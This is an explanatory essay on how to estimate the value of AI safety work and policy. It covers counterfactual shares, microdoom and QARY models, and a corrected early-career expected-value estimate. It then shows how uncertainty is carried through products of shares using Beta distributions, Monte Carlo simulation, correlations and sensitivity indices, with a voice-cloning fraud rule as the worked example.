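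These dates are hard to check. A charity that campaigned against lead paint in Malawi assumed that regulation would take one year with its campaign and nine years without it, and said the nine was a guess. Estimates of the chance of success are easier to test. Hickman reports a review of about 1,000 staff predictions, in which events given a 40 per cent chance happened about 35 per cent of the time. Nobody can do the same for the date on which a rival would have finished, because the grant changes what the rival does.

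Funders of the same project can also each claim the same benefit. When Coefficient Giving knows the costs, its rule is to take credit in proportion to the share it paid. This keeps funders from together claiming more benefit than the project produced.

### Microdooms

Some estimates skip the separate shares and relate the number of researchers directly to the risk of catastrophe. The best-known unit is the microdoom, a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe (human extinction or something comparably permanent). With 8 billion people alive, averting one microdoom saves 8,000 lives in expectation.

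A simple model from 2023 assumed that 350 people were working on AI safety, that the ideal number was 100,000, and that a workforce of that size would remove 20 percentage points of risk. Returns were logarithmic, so each doubling of the workforce removed the same amount:

risk removed, in percentage points = 20 × ln N ÷ ln 100,000

where N is the number of people. Going from 350 to 351 averts about 49 microdooms. The field has grown since then. A count in 2025 came to about 1,100 full-time workers, and rougher estimates are closer to 2,000. With 2,000 people, the same formula gives about 9 microdooms.

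The answer falls because, on a logarithmic curve, the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number already there. Raising the ideal size from 100,000 to a million only lowers the original 49 to 41. The choice of curve matters far more, as the next table shows. All three curves start at zero and remove 20 points of risk with 100,000 people.

| Shape of returns | Microdooms averted by one more person, 350 working | The same, 2,000 working |
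|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 49 | 9 |
| Square root | 17 | 7 |
| Straight line | 2 | 2 |

Nobody has measured the curve. The logarithmic one implies that the first 350 people had already removed 10 of the 20 points, which is a lot for such a small field. The curve could also be S-shaped. *When is AI safety research harmful?* argues that if AI is either safe or unsafe, extra research matters most when the field has done a moderate amount of work, and little when it has done very little or a great deal. On that view, an early researcher could contribute almost nothing, whereas the logarithmic curve implies that the earliest researchers contribute the most.

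A common mistake is to estimate what one more person would add by dividing the field's total effect by its headcount. If 350 people have removed 10 percentage points of risk, they have averted an average of 286 microdooms each, nearly six times what the logarithmic curve gives for one more person. The average is also far above what the median researcher averts, which is 31 in a variant of the model that assumes a tenth of the people do nine tenths of the good.

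The model has no term for replaceability because it adds a person to the field. That suits a donor who pays for a new post, but someone who competes for an existing post may leave the headcount at 2,000. With q at 0.7, the estimate for that person falls from 9 microdooms to fewer than 3.

### What a training programme adds

Training programmes are another step removed from the harm, since they try to produce the people who will do the research. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published models of several of these programmes that measure benefit in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* defines one QARY as a year of full-time work done now by a research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness (making models hard to fool). A professor's year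 counts ten times as much, and a doctoral student's counts a tenth as much. Work on a more relevant topic might count ten or a hundred times as much, and work on an irrelevant one counts as zero.

A programme's benefit is the number of QARYs its participants are expected to produce with it, minus the number they would produce without it. In the simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2 per cent chance of becoming a research scientist. Anyone who becomes one works for 58 years on a relevant topic instead of an irrelevant one. The expected benefit is 10 × 0.02 × 58 = 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

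The full models also adjust for ability, changes of topic and people who leave the field, and they discount research by 20 per cent for each year before it takes place.

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
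| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Prize competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Conference workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Conference social event | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

For comparison, paying a talented scientist for a year comes to 170 QARYs per $1 million.

The social event comes out about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. It cost about $15 per guest, and each guest accounts for nearly half a QARY in the model because a very slight shift in research topics adds up over hundreds of careers. To adjust for the counterfactual, the Center had to establish whether one evening shifts anybody's career, and it relied on practitioners' impressions. The event would still nearly match the workshop if the true shift were a tenth as large, but it would be worth nothing if there were no shift. The Center called its assumptions first-pass guesses and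 intended the models to support decisions, not determine them. The Atlas Fellowship also had aims other than AI safety, which its figure of 4.7 excludes.

The Center discounts later research because it believes early researchers can influence the direction of a small field. At 20 per cent a year, one year of research today is worth six years of research eight years from now, which counts heavily against programmes for teenagers. Someone who thinks the most useful work has to wait for more advanced models could instead value research more the later it comes.

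The models compare what participants would do with and without the programme, but leave out its effect on other people. If a student group helps a member win a doctoral place that another student interested in safety would otherwise have taken, the models count the member's research but don't subtract the research the other student would have done.

Surveys can replace some of the guesses. People's own accounts of what changed their careers are weak evidence, but they are better than an organiser's impression. Arb Research, a consultancy, asked former participants of AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, whether it had led them into the field. Some who now worked in AI safety said they had been heading there already. Arb Research's preferred estimate was that the camp converted 7.9 per cent of participants. If none of the people who didn't answer had been converted, the figure was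 4 out of 249, or 1.6 per cent. At $30,000 per new researcher and ten discounted years of work each, Arb Research gets 333 QARYs per $1 million, close to the Center's figure for undergraduate stipends. At the lower conversion rate, it would be about a fifth of that.

### One early-career researcher

*What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) estimates the dollar value of one more researcher. Hazem, a first-year university student choosing a career, set most inputs low to find a lower limit. Hazem estimated that a graduate entering the field in 2029 would do as much good as $13.6 million in donations to the health charities that the evaluator GiveWell recommends, or about $5 million for each year of work.

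The main inputs were as follows:

- The chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.75 per cent.
- Each doubling of all the safety research ever done cuts that chance by 5 per cent of its value.
- The graduate works for 3.6 years before AI overtakes human researchers, which counts as 1.7 years after an adjustment for inexperience. The field's total is about 15,000 years.
- About 90 billion people are at stake, including future generations.
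- Only 30 per cent of the graduate's work is additional, so q is 0.7.

(Multiplied together at Hazem's $4,000 per life, these give about half of the $13.6 million, so the calculator seems to contain something else.)

Hazem calls the 30 per cent a judgement call and found no measurements to base it on. The post says applications to a large training programme grow 1.8-fold a year while the number of working researchers grows only 1.25-fold, and treats this as a sign that researchers aren't fully replaceable. The figures seem to suggest the opposite, because an employer can more easily find someone else when applicants multiply faster than jobs, unless most of the new applicants are unsuitable.

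In May 2026, about six weeks after publication, a member of the forecasting group Samotsvety pointed out that the group's forecast, from 2022, was 25 per cent, not the 0.75 per cent Hazem had attributed to it. The estimate is proportional to this input, so correcting the 33-fold error raises the estimate from $13.6 million to about $450 million. Hazem had also cited a January 2026 Samotsvety forecast that doesn't exist. Hazem, who had used an AI model to help find sources, couldn't say where the 0.75 per cent came from and now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

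In the comments on *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, the forecaster agreed that the original inputs still work as a conservative case. That is fair, because the error made the estimate too low and the estimate was meant as a lower limit. But a reader couldn't have spotted the mistake from the answer, because neither $13.6 million nor $450 million is obviously absurd. The input also looked plausible, because it lay between the 0.38 per cent that superforecasters gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament and the 3 per cent that experts gave.

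The correction also brings Hazem's estimate closer to the microdooms model. Five per cent of 25 per cent is 1.25 percentage points of risk per doubling, and the 2023 model implies 1.2. With the stated inputs, Hazem's graduate then averts about 2 microdooms before the discount for replaceability and 0.6 after it. Much of the remaining gap from 9 microdooms comes from the short career and from counting all past research instead of the current workforce.

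### Research that adds to the harm

All these estimates assume that safety research reduces risk. The main objection is that it can also speed up AI development. Companies want systems that do what customers ask, and research that makes a system more obedient also makes it easier to sell. *When is AI safety research harmful?* gives the example of a cleaning robot that occasionally kills a baby. Nobody would buy it, so the company can't profit until somebody fixes the fault.

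The fix may not remove a rarer and much worse fault. Companies also accept more risk than the public would, because they would suffer only part of the harm from a catastrophe. Suppose a company will release a system only if it estimates the risk of disaster at below 5 per cent. The risk is 8 per cent, so the company doesn't release it. Research then cuts the risk to 4 per cent and the company releases the system, which raises the risk to the public from zero to 4 per cent. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research halves the risk. With these numbers, the research is worth doing if the chance of release without it is above one half.

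If another team would have published the same result, both its benefit and its harm would have happened anyway, so the net effect shrinks without changing sign, and harmful research remains harmful. The one exception is when outsiders do safety work that a company would have paid for itself. The safety gain is then zero, but the company can move its own staff to making AI more capable.

One reply is that some research is much less exposed to this problem. Companies have little reason to pay for highly theoretical work that anyone could use and that matters only for future systems, so outsiders who do it aren't freeing up company staff. But such work could do the most damage if it makes an advanced system look safe enough to release when it isn't. Another reply is that if failures come in degrees, every improvement reduces the harm somewhat, even when the overall safety problem remains unsolved.

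Some people also argue for continuing research while it is uncertain whether it does more good than harm, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to start one. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that a line of research can be very hard to stop once people earn a living from it, especially if only they can judge its value.

An analyst can include the possibility of harm directly in an estimate, as Rethink Priorities' simulation model does. In reply to a commenter who considered this the biggest omission from the estimate, Hazem suggested a 90 per cent chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10 per cent and a 10 per cent chance that it raises the risk by 10 per cent. The expected cut is then 8 per cent, so the chance of harm reduces the value by only a fifth. The chance of harm would have to be 50 per cent, or the harm nine times as large as the benefit,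 to cancel the expected benefit.

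## Carrying the uncertainty through to the result

The estimate that the voice-cloning rule averts $90 million a year uses a single number for each share, but nobody would know those numbers exactly. An analyst who puts adoption at 0.7 wouldn't be surprised to learn it was 0.6, and the substitution share could be almost any value between 0 and 1. To find out how uncertain the result is, the analyst replaces each number with a probability distribution and works out the distribution of the product.

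### Distributions for the shares

A share can't fall below 0 or rise above 1, so an ordinary bell curve suits it badly. The usual choice is the Beta distribution, which stays within those limits and can lean either way. It has two parameters, α and β, and its height at x is proportional to

x^(α − 1) × (1 − x)^(β − 1)

A Beta(α, β) distribution has mean m = α ÷ (α + β) and variance m(1 − m) ÷ (α + β + 1). The parameters behave roughly like counts of past cases. Using Beta(16, 4) for the detection rate implies about as much confidence as having seen the filter block 16 out of 20 attempts. Beta(160, 40) has the same mean, 0.8, but its standard deviation is 0.03 instead of 0.09.

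The table lists a distribution for each share in the example. Baseline harm stays fixed at $1,000 million. Leakage is Beta(2, 8) and substitution is Beta(3, 2), but the table shows 1 − l and 1 − u because those are the factors multiplied in the chain. Subtracting a Beta-distributed share from 1 swaps its two parameters. The coefficient of variation, c, is the standard deviation divided by the mean.

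| Share | Distribution | Mean | 80% range | c | 1 + c² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption, a | Beta(7, 3) | 0.7 | 0.51–0.87 | 0.20 | 1.039 |
| Detection rate, d | Beta(16, 4) | 0.8 | 0.68–0.90 | 0.11 | 1.012 |
| Not leaked, 1 − l | Beta(8, 2) | 0.8 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.15 | 1.023 |
| Not substituted, 1 − u | Beta(2, 3) | 0.4 | 0.14–0.68 | 0.50 | 1.250 |
| Harm response, r | Beta(2, 2) | 0.5 | 0.20–0.80 | 0.45 | 1.200 |

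Experts rarely think in terms of α and β, but they can give a range. Suppose one of them expects adoption to be about 0.7, with an 80 per cent chance that it lies between 0.52 and 0.88. On a bell curve an 80 per cent range is 2.56 standard deviations wide, so the standard deviation, s, is roughly 0.36 ÷ 2.56 = 0.141. Rearranging the variance formula gives

α + β = m(1 − m) ÷ s² − 1 = 0.21 ÷ 0.0198 − 1 = 9.6

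Seven tenths of that is 6.7, which is α, and the remaining 2.9 is β, so Beta(7, 3) is close enough. The shortcut is less accurate for ranges that are very wide or close to 0 or 1. For those, a computer can try different values of α and β until the curve's range matches the expert's.

Murray and colleagues ask each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a level of confidence that the truth lies between them. They fit Beta distributions to probabilities. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attacks, they use the PERT distribution, a stretched Beta whose mean is

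(lowest value + 4 × most likely value + highest value) ÷ 6

The same method would also suit baseline harm. If voice fraud without the rule could do anywhere from $600 million to $2,000 million of harm, and $1,000 million is most likely, the mean is $1,100 million.

An expert's best guess may be the most likely value, not the mean. Under Beta(2, 3), the most likely value of 1 − u is 0.33 and the mean is 0.4. An analyst who uses 0.33 as the mean gets $75 million instead of $90 million.

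### The mean and standard deviation of a product

If the inputs are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means, so giving every share a distribution leaves the mean at $90 million.

The variance takes one more step. The variance of any input is the mean of its square minus the square of its mean, so the mean of its square is m²(1 + c²). For independent inputs, the means of the squares multiply too. The mean of the squared product is therefore the product of all the m² terms times the product of all the (1 + c²) terms. Subtracting the squared mean, and then dividing by it, leaves

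c² of the product = (1 + c₁²) × (1 + c₂²) × … × (1 + cₙ²) − 1

The statistician Leo Goodman published this formula for two inputs in 1960. In a short sequel, *A Note on the Exact Variance of Products* (1961), he extended it to any number of inputs and noted that Shellard had already used it in 1952.

In the example, the numbers in the table's last column multiply to 1.613. So c² is 0.613, c is 0.78, and the standard deviation of the harm averted is $70 million, more than three quarters of the mean. If baseline harm were uncertain too, with a standard deviation of $300 million, the standard deviation of the harm averted would rise only to $78 million.

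Many textbooks use a simpler rule that adds the squared coefficients of variation, which gives $65 million here. The simpler rule always understates the variance, as Goodman showed for a product of two independent inputs. The error is negligible when every input is known to within a few per cent, but few estimates of AI safety measures have inputs that precise.

### Why the mean is higher than the median

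The averted harm can't fall below zero, but it can reach several times its mean of $90 million if most of the shares turn out to be high. A few large values pull the mean above the median of $72 million, so the rule has a 60 per cent chance of averting less than the mean.

The geometric mean, calculated by averaging the logarithms and converting back, is $63 million here. It gives low values a lot of weight because halving a number changes its logarithm as much as doubling it does.

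Logarithms also offer a quick way to get a range. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms of its factors, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a bell curve. A product of many independent shares is therefore approximately lognormal, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. In the example, the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.935. An 80 per cent range extends 1.28 standard deviations each way, which means dividing and multiplying the geometric mean by

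e^(1.28 × 0.935) = 3.31

The approximate 80 per cent range is therefore $19 million to $209 million.

The exact range is $18 million to $186 million. The lognormal curve is good enough for a rough idea of the spread, but with only five factors, two of them much wider than the rest, the logarithm of their product is still lopsided. The curve also uses the geometric mean as the median, which puts the median $9 million too low, and it allows a small chance that the rule averts more fraud than there is.

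Whether to use the mean or the median depends on what the decision-maker cares about. Suppose the rule would cost banks, customers and voice-cloning companies $80 million a year in total. The mean harm averted is $90 million, but the median is $72 million, and there is a 55 per cent chance that the rule costs more than it averts. The mean still exceeds the cost because the rule gains more when it succeeds than it loses when it fails. A government that adopted fifty rules like this one, with independent uncertainties, could expect to avert about $4,500 million of harm a year at a cost of $4,000 million, but it would reject all fifty if it went by the median.

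The mean is the right average for weighing total benefits against total costs. The median indicates what a single rule will probably achieve, which may matter to a minister who has promised a particular result. Neither is enough when the damage isn't proportional to the amount lost. If a bank would collapse after losing $950 million to fraud, the analyst needs the probability that losses stay below that.

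### Monte Carlo simulation

The formulas above cover a plain product of independent shares. For anything more complicated, and often for a plain product too, analysts let a computer draw the inputs at random. The procedure, called Monte Carlo simulation, has four steps:

1. Draw one value for each share from its distribution.
2. Put the values through the chain and record the averted harm.
3. Repeat this many thousands of times.
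4. Take the mean of the recorded results, and sort them to find the median and the range.

Three draws might look like this:

| a | d | 1 − l | 1 − u | r | Averted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 0.64 | $75 million |
| 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 | $156 million |
| 0.73 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.31 | 0.27 | $42 million |

The average of the draws has a standard error equal to their standard deviation, $70 million, divided by the square root of the number of draws. The average will usually be within two standard errors of the true mean, or within $14 million after 100 draws and $1.4 million after 10,000. More draws won't make the rule's effect any less uncertain, because the $70 million standard deviation reflects what the analyst doesn't know about the shares.

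### Multiplying the low ends

People without a simulation often multiply all the low ends together for a pessimistic estimate and all the high ends for an optimistic one. With the 80 per cent ranges above, this gives $6 million and $404 million.

The range from $6 million to $404 million contains the true value 98 per cent of the time, even though it was built from five 80 per cent ranges. Each share has a 10 per cent chance of being below its low end, so the chance that all five are below theirs is one in 100,000. Usually, when some shares are low, others are high enough to partly offset them. The averted harm has a 2 per cent chance of being below $6 million and about a 0.2 per cent chance of being above $404 million.

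Multiplying the low ends of the shares gives the right low end for the result only if all the shares rise and fall exactly together. Otherwise the range comes out too wide, and more so with each added step, so an analyst who splits a share into three parts to be careful will end up with a less useful range.

### When the errors are related

The shares may be partly correlated. The chain rule doesn't account for errors in the estimates, and an analyst who overestimates one share may overestimate another for the same reason.

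This seems likely for 1 − u and r. If most voice fraudsters are opportunists, few of them will install other software, and many of those left without a cloned voice will give up, so both shares will be high. If most are professionals, both shares will be low. An error in estimating the mix of opportunists and professionals therefore shifts both shares in the same direction.

For two inputs X and Y with correlation ρ,

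mean of XY = mean of X × mean of Y × (1 + ρ × c of X × c of Y)

With a correlation of +0.5 between 1 − u and r, the last factor is 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.45 = 1.11, and the mean rises from $90 million to $100 million. With a correlation of −0.5, the mean falls to $80 million. A positive correlation also widens the spread, because high values of the two shares tend to coincide.

The correction contains both coefficients of variation, so correlation between two inputs matters only when both are very uncertain. The same correlation of +0.5 between adoption and the detection rate would raise the mean by just 1 per cent. But small corrections add up, and if every pair of shares had a correlation of +0.5, the mean would be around $125 million.

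A negative correlation can arise when the analyst knows the product of two shares better than either share. Suppose police records show that, of the money remaining after leakage, a fifth disappears, but not whether this is because few fraudsters found a substitute or because many gave up. If 1 − u is higher than the analyst thinks, r must be lower. Drawing the two independently would overstate the uncertainty in their product. It would be better to enter the fifth directly instead of the two shares.

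The correlation is usually unknown, but the analyst can work out how much it could change the result. A correlation must lie between −1 and 1, so whatever the relation between 1 − u and r, the mean lies between about $70 million and $110 million. If the decision would be the same at either value, the correlation doesn't affect it. Otherwise, the analyst can show the results for correlations of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 and say which seems most plausible.

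Another option is to model the common cause. In a simple version, fraudsters are equally likely to be mostly opportunists, with 1 − u at 0.5 and r at 0.6, or mostly professionals, with 1 − u at 0.3 and r at 0.4. The two shares still average 0.4 and 0.5, but their product averages 0.21 instead of 0.20, which raises the mean to $94 million. Murray and colleagues prefer this approach where they can identify the cause, such as an attacker's skill. Where they can't, they suggest copulas, formulas that link the random draws without changing any input's own distribution. They left copulas out of their own cyber risk models to keep those models simple.

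The variance is harder to correct than the mean. *On the Exact Covariance of Products of Random Variables* (Bohrnstedt and Goldberger, 1969) restates Goodman's result for both independent and dependent inputs. The dependent version requires the correlation and also averages such as that of one error squared times the other error. Hardly anyone could estimate these, so in practice it is easier to simulate.

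### From alien civilisations to AI risk

A well-known example of how distributions can change a result comes from astronomy. The Drake equation estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form and the share of habitable planets where life begins. Astronomers usually enter one number for each factor and often get a large answer. The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why, if there are so many civilisations, nobody has detected any.

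Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the puzzle comes from treating those numbers as certain. They start with an invented case where the chance that intelligent life arises at a star is the product of nine factors. Each factor is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. If all nine are set to the midpoint of 0.1, the chance is one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have 100 with intelligent life on average, and the probability that it has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

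Drawing the nine factors at random instead gives an empty galaxy 21 per cent of the time. The mean number of civilisations is still 100, as it must be for independent factors, but the median is only about 9. In many of the draws one or two factors are close to zero, and high values of the others can't make up for that because no factor exceeds 0.2.

They then did the same for the real equation in two ways. First, they picked a published estimate of each factor at random, multiplied these together, and repeated this many times. Second, they used their own judgement of how uncertain each factor is. For the rate at which life begins, they used a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

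| Source of the distributions | Mean number of civilisations | Median | Chance that the number is below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published estimates | 53 million | 100 | 30% |
| Sandberg, Drexler and Ord's judgement | 27 million | 0.32 | 52% |

So someone can expect 27 million civilisations on average and still think it more likely than not that we are alone. (These are expected numbers, so they can be below 1.) Sandberg and colleagues treat the factors as independent. They tested two possible sources of dependence, the spread of life between planets and bursts of radiation that sterilise many planets at once, and found only a modest effect. They also warn that seven factors are too few for the result to be lognormal when the distribution of one of them has such an odd shape.

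In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates applied the first of these methods to the risk that humanity loses control of AI. In 2021 the researcher Joe Carlsmith had split a similar risk into six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and multiplied his estimates to get about 5 per cent by 2070. Bates asked 42 readers of online forums for their own probabilities for steps like these. A simulation then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times.

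Bates's headline estimate of the risk was 1.6 per cent. Bates also concluded that the risk is more likely than not to be below 3 per cent, and that "means are misleading" for a product this uncertain. On this view, funders should plan separately for a world where the risk is very low and one where it is very high.

The 1.6 per cent is a geometric mean of the odds, while the ordinary mean of the same simulated results is about 9.6 per cent. Simulation can't shift the mean of a product of independent inputs, so the headline figure is low because of the choice of average. Commenters on the essay argued that this was the wrong average for a funder. Suppose a risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 49 per cent. About 25 of every hundred such risks will end in disaster, so a fair bet has to use 25 per cent, but the geometric mean of the odds gives 9 per cent. Bates replied that there was a reasonable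 case for either average and that the distribution mattered more than both.

The commenters seem to be right about bets. The Fermi paradox is different because the Drake equation produces a number of civilisations, and the question is whether there are any at all. An extra million civilisations hardly affects the answer if the galaxy already has a million, so the mean number is a poor guide. In Bates's calculation the product is already the probability in question, and the mean of an uncertain probability is simply the probability. (Some statisticians do favour the geometric mean of odds for combining several forecasters' opinions, which is a separate problem from deciding how to act on one's own uncertainty.)

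Bates's method also assumes that a person's answers to different steps are unrelated. One commenter imagined two people, one who gives every step 10 per cent and one who gives every step 99 per cent. The first puts the total risk at one in a million and the second at 94 per cent, for an average of 47 per cent. Picking one of their two answers at random for each step gives a mean of only 2.6 per cent, because most of the resulting combinations mix the two outlooks in a way that neither person believes.

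The real survey showed the same effect, but smaller. When Bates kept each person's answers together, the mean rose from 9.6 to 17.3 per cent and the geometric mean from 1.6 to 2.3 per cent. Missing answers account for some of the difference, but most of it probably arises because people who worry about one step tend to worry about the others. Murray and colleagues avoid the problem by drawing all the inputs for each run from a single expert.

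### Averages that take billions of draws

In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities built a simulation to compare projects in global health, animal welfare and existential risk on one scale. It draws 150,000 values for each input. Whether a project works is also set at random in each run. If a campaign has a 30 per cent chance of failing, 30 per cent of the runs record no benefit. A simpler model would cut the benefit of every run by 30 per cent. Both methods give the same mean, but simulating failure also shows how often the money would be wasted.

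For projects to prevent human extinction, 150,000 draws were far too few. When the model allowed for a long future, the average switched between positive and negative from one run of the program to the next, and it stabilized only after billions of draws.

A commenter suggested that this happens because a single project might have only a one in 100,000 chance of making the difference between extinction and survival. In 150,000 draws, that happens once or twice, and there is a 22 per cent chance that it doesn't happen at all. To get the average right to within about 1 per cent, the simulation would need some 10,000 of these decisive draws, which means a billion draws in total. The decisive draws also vary in value, because some projects backfire and the value of the future depends on how long humanity lasts and how fast it spreads into space. One extreme draw can therefore outweigh all the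 rest and determine whether the average is positive or negative.

The commenter also suggested fixing this by splitting the calculation. The analyst uses ordinary arithmetic to find the chance that the project is decisive, simulates the value of the future only for cases where it is, and multiplies the two. All 150,000 draws are then useful. The same method would help with any safety measure meant to prevent a rare disaster.

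Such averages depend on extreme values, for which there is the least evidence, and more computing power can't fix that. Rethink Priorities found that rare combinations of extreme inputs accounted for much of the expected value even of fairly ordinary projects. The analyst's choice of upper limit for a distribution, which is often somewhat arbitrary, can therefore determine the result.

Correlations matter more here too. The model draws its inputs independently, so it could miss links between them. In Rethink Priorities' example, if projects are more likely to backfire in the futures where humanity would spread fastest through space, the expected value of preventing extinction might be hugely negative. Nobody has shown that this link exists, and Rethink Priorities thinks assuming independence may be the best anyone can do until someone proposes a specific correlation.

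### Is simulation needed at all?

Another commenter asked why Rethink Priorities uses simulation at all. If cost-effectiveness is a product of a few random quantities, one can calculate its distribution directly, which is more accurate and possibly faster.

This is clearly true for the voice-cloning example. A pocket calculator is enough to compute the mean and standard deviation. Even the exact range has a formula, because the Beta parameters are whole numbers. The negative logarithm of adoption has the same distribution as the sum of three exponential waiting times with rates of 7, 8 and 9. The negative logarithm of the whole chain is distributed as a sum of fourteen such waiting times, whose distribution has long been known.

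Rethink Priorities replied that direct calculation "will work until it doesn't, and then it won't work at all". Models change as people argue about them. An analyst may want to add a chance that the rule pushes fraudsters towards something worse, so that displacement exceeds 100 per cent, or let adoption collapse when a rival releases an unrestricted model. Each change takes one more line in a simulation but could make the formula useless. One of the model's developers later wrote code for the direct approach. He found the algebraic shortcuts easy, but calculating arbitrary distributions numerically was much harder because it involved so many special cases.

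Both sides have a point, and an analyst can easily use both methods. The formula gives the exact mean of the plain product, so it is a good check on a simulation. If a simulation with these five independent shares gives a mean of $97 million after 100,000 draws, the program has a mistake.

### Dividing by an uncertain cost

Rethink Priorities reports its results as benefit per $1,000, and many funders do something similar. This means dividing by a cost, which is often uncertain too. When it is, the mean of benefit divided by cost generally differs from the mean benefit divided by the mean cost.

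Suppose the rule is equally likely to cost $20 million or $100 million a year, regardless of how much harm it averts. The mean cost is $60 million, so $90 million of averted harm works out to $1.50 per dollar of cost. But the rule averts about $4.50 per dollar if it costs $20 million and $0.90 if it costs $100 million, and the average of those two ratios is about $2.70.

The right figure for a government that has to pay whatever the rule turns out to cost is $1.50, because total harm averted divided by total cost would come to about that over many such rules. The higher figure is right for a donor with a fixed budget who can buy more of a programme when it turns out to be cheap. If the cost is lognormal and independent of the benefit, the average ratio is 1 + c² times the ratio of averages, where c is the cost's coefficient of variation. If c is 0.5, the average ratio is 25 per cent higher.

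A government can avoid the issue by subtracting the cost from the averted harm. The mean net benefit is the mean averted harm minus the mean cost, or $30 million a year, even if the two are correlated. Subtraction also avoids a worse problem, which arises when the distribution of costs includes values near zero. If an analyst describes the cost as a bell curve with a mean of $60 million and a standard deviation of $30 million, about 2 per cent of the draws will be negative, and a few will be so close to zero that the ratio runs into the thousands, positive or negative. That ratio has no mean, so the average from a simulation will be different every time it is run.

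## Which assumptions matter most

The voice-cloning rule averts $90 million in harm a year on average, with a standard deviation of $70 million. An official who has to defend that estimate will want to know which of the five shares matters most. She might want to improve the rule, find where the estimate is likely to be wrong, or choose the one study she can fund before Parliament votes. In this example, substitution matters most for all three purposes. Adoption and detection matter a good deal for improving the rule but very little for the other two purposes.

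### Elasticities

The elasticity of an input is the percentage change in the result when the input rises by 1 per cent. Averted harm is proportional to baseline harm, adoption, detection and the harm response, so each has an elasticity of +1. For example, if adoption rises by 1 per cent, from 0.7 to 0.707, averted harm also rises by 1 per cent.

Leakage and substitution work differently because the chain contains 1 − l and 1 − u. When u rises by 1 per cent of its value, 1 − u falls by 0.01 × u. As a proportion of 1 − u, that is 0.01 × u ÷ (1 − u), so

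elasticity of u = −u ÷ (1 − u)

and the same formula holds for l. In the example, the elasticity is −0.25 for leakage (at 0.2) and −1.5 for substitution (at 0.6). At a substitution share of 0.9 it would be −9, and at 0.95 it would be −19.

Because of these large values, small disagreements about substitution matter a great deal when substitutes are plentiful. Moving u from 90 to 95 per cent halves the averted harm, because the share of people without a substitute falls from 10 to 5 per cent, whereas moving adoption from 90 to 95 per cent adds less than 6 per cent. If an expert puts substitution at "90 per cent, give or take five", the averted harm is three times as high at the bottom of her range as at the top, though she may think her answer is precise. It is safer to ask her how many people would be left without a substitute.

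A regulator is more likely to think in percentage points than in percentage changes, so the next table shows the effect of improving each share by ten points.

| Share | Elasticity | Improvement | Extra harm averted per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution, u | −1.5 | 0.6 to 0.5 | $22 million |
| Harm response, r | +1 | 0.5 to 0.6 | $18 million |
| Adoption, a | +1 | 0.7 to 0.8 | $13 million |
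| Detection rate, d | +1 | 0.8 to 0.9 | $11 million |
| Leakage, l | −0.25 | 0.2 to 0.1 | $11 million |

Raising the detection rate by ten percentage points may still be the best use of resources. A service can improve its filter, but nobody knows how to make fraudsters give up more easily, and closing off substitutes could require negotiating with foreign governments.

The elasticities of +1 also hold only for a plain product. Suppose the fraud that moves to other software grows by 10 per cent there, so that the rule averts $63 million. The averted harm is now a gain minus a loss, and the elasticity becomes 1.4 for the harm response and −2.6 for substitution. The elasticities grow in magnitude as the gain and the loss come closer to cancelling out. Subtracting the cost of the rule has a similar effect. If the rule costs $60 million a year and the moved fraud does not grow, the net benefit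 is $30 million, and a 10 per cent fall in adoption cuts it by 30 per cent.

### Separating leverage from uncertainty

Adoption and the harm response have the same elasticity, so a 10 per cent error in either changes the estimate by the same percentage. But a 10 per cent error in adoption would be fairly ordinary, while the harm response could easily be off by half. How much of the uncertainty each share causes depends on both its elasticity and the width of its range.

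The usual tool is the first-order Sobol index, or variance share. It is the part of the result's variance that would be expected to vanish if someone learned the true value of one input. For a product of independent inputs the formula is short. If the analyst learns that an input is 20 per cent above its mean, her expected result also rises by 20 per cent. Her expected result therefore varies with that input in exact proportion, and the coefficient of variation, c, is the same for both. Dividing the variance this causes by the total variance gives

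variance share of an input = c² of the input ÷ c² of the product

The value of c² is 0.25 for substitution (calculated for 1 − u) and 0.613 for the whole product. Substitution's variance share is therefore 0.25 ÷ 0.613, or 41 per cent.

| Share | c² | Variance share | Including interactions | Share of the variance of the logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution | 0.250 | 41% | 53% | 48% |
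| Harm response | 0.200 | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Adoption | 0.039 | 6% | 10% | 6% |
| Leakage | 0.023 | 4% | 6% | 3% |
| Detection rate | 0.012 | 2% | 3% | 2% |
| Interactions | – | 15% | – | – |

Learning the detection rate exactly would reduce the standard deviation of the averted harm from $70 million to $69 million, while learning the substitution share exactly would reduce it to about $54 million. Companies test their filters far more often than they follow up on the people they turn away, probably because a filter is easier to test.

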